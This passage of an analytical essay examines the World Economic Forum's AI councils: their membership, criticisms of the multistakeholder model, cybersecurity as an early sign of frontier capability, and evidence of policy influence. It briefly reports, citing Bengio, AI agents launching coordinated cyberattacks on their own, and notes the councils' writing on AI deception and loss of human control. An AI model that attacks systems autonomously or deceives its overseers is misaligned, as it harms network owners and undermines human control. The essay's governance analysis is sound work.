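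The argument is convincing for measures that are cheap or would be useful even if AGI doesn't come soon. It is weaker for expensive measures that pay off only if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure would prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years and would be useless otherwise. If it costs $10 million, it is worth buying when the chance of AGI in that period is above 1%, so nearly all forecasters could agree on it. If it costs $400 million, the chance has to be above 40%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% will then disagree about whether to buy it, and scenario planning alone won't resolve their disagreement.

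Governments can avoid part of this problem by preparing the expensive measures in advance and putting them into effect only when there are signs that AGI is close. The meeting in the Capitol had also discussed which signs to watch, and the AGI council proposed an answer in its last paper.

### Cybersecurity as an early indicator

The council published *Cybersecurity as an early indicator of frontier AI capabilities* in July 2026. Frontier AI means the most advanced models at a given time. The council suggested that these models' new abilities may appear in cybersecurity, in both attack and defence, before they appear in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It also suggested that cybersecurity could indicate how fast AI is progressing. The paper ends with recommendations for strengthening preparedness and governance worldwide.

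The idea is plausible because breaking into a computer network requires combining many abilities. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. It is also hard to dispute whether the attacker got in.

By July there was already a prominent example. In April, the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* (2026) discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity capabilities had alarmed governments and investors. US officials had reportedly begun urging large financial institutions to test such systems in controlled conditions, and fears about them had reportedly contributed to swings in technology shares. The council was writing three months later, so Mythos cannot count as a successful prediction, and later events are a fairer test.

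In September, Bengio described coordinated cyberattacks that agents had launched on their own, which fits the AGI council's view that advanced abilities show up in cybersecurity. But he dated the attacks only to "recent months", so some may have come before the paper. The attacks are also weak evidence that advanced abilities appear in cybersecurity first, because they do not show that other abilities improved later. Nor do they measure how fast AI is progressing.

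There is some evidence that ordinary benchmarks gave as much warning. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, discusses an early 2025 forecast that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%, only slightly above the trend. The Forum finds that the ability to discover real software flaws also followed its trend, which it traces back to an AI agent that found and patched a flaw in a widely used database program in the summer of 2024. Anyone who had followed these trends could have expected a model roughly as capable as Mythos.

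The two kinds of evidence overlap, because a model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at finding weaknesses in it. In practice, they differ in how long they stay useful. A benchmark score of 93% leaves little room to show further progress, whereas developers keep writing new software with new flaws for a model to find.

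## Who sits on the councils, and what their work has changed

On the AGI council's page, the World Economic Forum names only two of the roughly 20 members, the co-chairs Bengio and Murakami. The United Nations is more open about its own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) opens with the members' names and countries.

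Forum papers often list contributors at the end, as *AI Value Alignment* (2024) does. These lists may not match a council's membership, because they can include Forum staff and outside reviewers and leave out members who did not work on the paper. The same caution applies to *The AI Governance Journey*, the Global AI Council's 2021 report.

### Ten known members

Some members of the AI councils are known from other sources. The 2015 Davos programme included three. Three more have short profiles on the Forum's website, titled *Luke Muehlhauser*, *Patrick Lin* and *Edson Prestes*. Another two mention a council in their biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Together with the current co-chairs, they bring the number of known members to ten.

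| Council | Member | Position | Country of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Agenda Council on AI and Robotics | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | United States |
| | Justine Cassell | Carnegie Mellon University | United States |
| | Corinna Lathan | Chief executive, AnthroTronix | United States |
| | Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (nonprofit) | United States |
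| Global Future Council on AI and Robotics | Patrick Lin | California Polytechnic State University | United States |
| Global Future Council on the Future of AI | Virginia Dignum (co-chair) | Umeå University | Sweden |
| | Vilas Dhar | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | United States |
| | Edson Prestes | Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul | Brazil |
| Global Future Council on AGI | Yoshua Bengio (co-chair) | University of Montreal | Canada |
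| | Akiko Murakami (co-chair) | Executive director, Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan |

Six of the ten known members worked at universities, two at nonprofits, one at a company and one at a government institute. Six worked in the United States, and one each in Canada, Brazil, Sweden and Japan. Membership may have become more international, since all five known members of the two older councils worked in the United States, but only one of the five from the later councils did.

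Ten people are too few to establish that, and they are not a random sample. Academics tend to list every committee in their biographies, which probably explains why only one of the ten is from business, while the Forum reports that a third of the whole network is. Still, nobody on the list works for a large AI developer. The co-chairs of the Global AI Council, by contrast, were the president of Microsoft and Kai-Fu Lee, whom the World Economic Forum (2019) listed as chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Both had a direct financial interest in how governments regulated AI.

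The council on AI for Humanity is the hardest to assess. It spent ten months mapping sources of bias for *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in AI*, which the World Economic Forum (2022) published in June 2022. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI, called the council's members a "diverse group".

### The case for the multistakeholder model

The Forum's councils bring together companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. The Forum gives three main reasons for this: governments lack expertise, rivals need somewhere to talk, and technology moves faster than official institutions.

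The argument for putting AI companies on the councils is that the people who build AI know things about it that officials don't. When the Forum set up its technology councils in 2019, five of the G7 countries and more than 100 organisations had already joined its wider network to write and test policy frameworks. These tests can show officials whether a rule works before it becomes law. These are good reasons for a government to consult companies, but it can do so without letting a foundation choose which ones.

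The World Economic Forum argued in 2026 that there is "real value in creating space for dialogue" when debates are becoming more polarised. The Forum can invite an American company and a Chinese one to the same meeting without either government having to make a concession first. The UN can do this too. Its advisory body on AI had 39 members, including executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, two professors from Chinese institutions and the director of an AI centre in Moscow.

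eTrade for all's *We must come together to ensure an AI future* argues for the AI Governance Alliance. It calls proposals from the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 promising but "not enough" alone, because generative AI is developing so quickly.

The AGI council published its primer seven months after its term began in March 2025. As a rough comparison, the UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report eleven months after the General Assembly established it in August 2025, but the UN spent about half of that time choosing members. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, did not present his list of names until February 2026, and the General Assembly still had to consider it, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Once the panel had members, it took no more than five months to produce the report.

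The Forum saves time mainly on appointments. The UN has to give every member state a chance to object, whereas the Forum can invite 20 people without asking anyone. Critics of the Forum object to that freedom.

### The criticisms

In a 2016 essay for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group in Amsterdam, the former UN official Harris Gleckman objected that the organiser of a multistakeholder body decides which groups count as stakeholders and who represents them. In a body made up of governments, by contrast, each delegate answers to a state, and in a democracy voters can replace that state's leaders. Gleckman saw the Forum as a leading promoter of the multistakeholder model and pointed to the review of global governance it had launched in 2009.

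Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom, two Swedish researchers, studied the Forum through interviews and observation at its meetings. In *Discreet Power* (2018), they argued that it has no formal authority over states or companies and gains influence quietly, by choosing whom to invite and what to discuss. On this view, the Forum exercises power over its AI councils before the experts have written anything. For example, it chose the AGI council's subject, and the council's first question assumed that the "path to AGI" was something to explore.

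The largest protest came in 2019, after the United Nations and the Forum signed a partnership agreement on subjects including health, climate change and digital cooperation. More than 400 civil society organisations signed an open letter asking Guterres to end the agreement. They objected that it would give the heads of large companies privileged access to the UN.

All three criticisms concern the Forum as a whole or how it works, but they also apply to the AI councils because the Forum selects their members and pays their staff. The makeup of the Forum's leadership partly supports the criticisms. Its annual report for 2025–2026 lists Laurence Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche as co-chairs. The trustees include Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products, and Orit Gadiesh of Bain, one of the consulting firms that help to write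 the Alliance's reports. The heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are also trustees, but neither they nor the company executives answer to voters for what the Forum does.

One reply to the charge that the councils govern without permission is that they only give advice. A government that dislikes a council's paper can ignore it, so the paper needs no more of a democratic mandate than a professor's book does. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it is less convincing as an answer to Garsten and Sörbom, because the councils' work, unlike a professor's book, comes with an invitation to Davos.

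The content of the papers is a better defence. The AGI council has written mostly about deception, loss of control and the dangers of competition, whereas one would expect reassuring papers if companies controlled the councils through their fees. Companies could still influence what the council leaves out, and warnings about future systems may hurt them less than demands about the products they sell now. The Forum said in 2026 that it had an opportunity to strengthen its governance. Stronger governance could improve oversight of the Forum's management, but it would not make the councils accountable to the public unless someone outside the Forum gained a say in appointments.

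The criticism that best fits the AI councils is that voluntary principles can replace law. A company that has adopted such principles can tell legislators that they don't need to act. The 2018 paper on discrimination is open to this objection because it relied on companies to act voluntarily. When few governments had rules for machine learning, a voluntary standard was better than none, but that defence has weakened since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Still, to show that the paper did harm, a critic would need an example of a government that held off legislating because of it.

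### Where the papers have been used

The evidence that the 2018 paper had influence is weaker than a citation in a law or official guideline, or a company changing its products and crediting the paper. UNICEF and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre both posted it, and Canada's Future Skills Centre included it in an online library under the title *How To Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes In Machine Learning*. The Canadian entry repeats the paper's own summary and names no company or agency that applied the recommendations. The listings show that people working on human rights and employment thought the paper worth reading.

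Later laws contain ideas similar to the paper's, but that doesn't show that the paper influenced them. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, which resembles the paper's right to understanding. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, two years before the paper, already let people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene, which is close to what the council meant by redress. European legislators therefore had their own earlier law to build on, and the council may well have drawn on it too.

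"Positive AI Economic Futures" (Russell and Susskind, 2021) has a clearer record of use, as teaching material. It is on the reading list of the governance course in AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, and is also available to students as a recording. The course uses it as a source of examples of positive outcomes and points to its discussion of why people find it hard to predict the future.

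The organisers warn students that the report's first section came out before ChatGPT, which seems to have changed experts' predictions of when AI could do most mental work, and refer them to newer estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey. The report's forecasts have become outdated faster than its descriptions of possible good futures.

This is direct evidence that the report was used, since the course's organisers chose it and explained why. One might expect this kind of influence from a paper that offered six futures and recommended none of them, because a teacher can ask students which future they would prefer, while a legislator could not easily turn the paper into a bill. Some of those students may go on to work in AI policy, but it would be very hard to trace a later decision to one reading among many.

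### Members' posts in other bodies

Council members hold many influential positions elsewhere. According to the World Economic Forum, Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support. He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop AI systems that are safe by design. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN's announcement of the panel's report. Murakami runs the institute that advises on AI safety in Japan.

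Members of the previous council were almost as well connected. Dignum and Dhar both sat on the UN's advisory body and on expert groups at the OECD. Dignum had also belonged to the European Union's expert group on AI and led UNICEF's guidance on AI and children. Prestes served on an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation, according to ICGAI.

These posts let members pass on a council's ideas, but they don't show that anyone acted on those ideas. The Forum and the UN both look for well-known experts, so some overlap is likely even if each ignores the other. Suppose each chose at random from the same 400 prominent people in AI policy (an invented figure). A council of 20 and an advisory body of 39 would then share about two members, the same as the number whose UN biographies mention the council.

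Council members can also bring in ideas from other bodies. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, two months before the AGI council's term began. If the council's primer resembles the report, Bengio most likely brought ideas from it to the council. The UN's advisory body recommended an international scientific panel in its final report of September 2024. The previous council published *AI Value Alignment* a month later, too late to influence that recommendation, though Dignum and Dhar could have told their UN colleagues about points raised in the council's meetings.

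Bengio's experience at the UN suggests that one shared member may be able to change little. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, Glenn (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "unfortunately no AGI working group" on the UN panel. One group covers misalignment and related safety and security issues. He reportedly said that most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems but not its possible consequence, a loss of human control. The resistance came from members with links to industry and from "ordinary academics".

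The remark is second-hand, and Glenn, who reported it, is not neutral. He wants the UN to hold a special session on AGI, and his slides propose that the panel set up a working group on it. But the remark is credible because it is an admission of failure by someone who wanted a different result. In May 2026, Bengio co-chaired both bodies, and the AGI council had just published two papers on subjects he wanted the UN panel to take more seriously. Even so, he had not persuaded his UN colleagues to give AGI its own group.

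There would be better evidence that a council had caused a policy if an official credited its paper, or if a draft policy changed after the paper came out to include a new proposal from it. Even then, the influence of the AGI council's advice on no-regrets actions would be hard to trace, because the same idea was already circulating in Washington.
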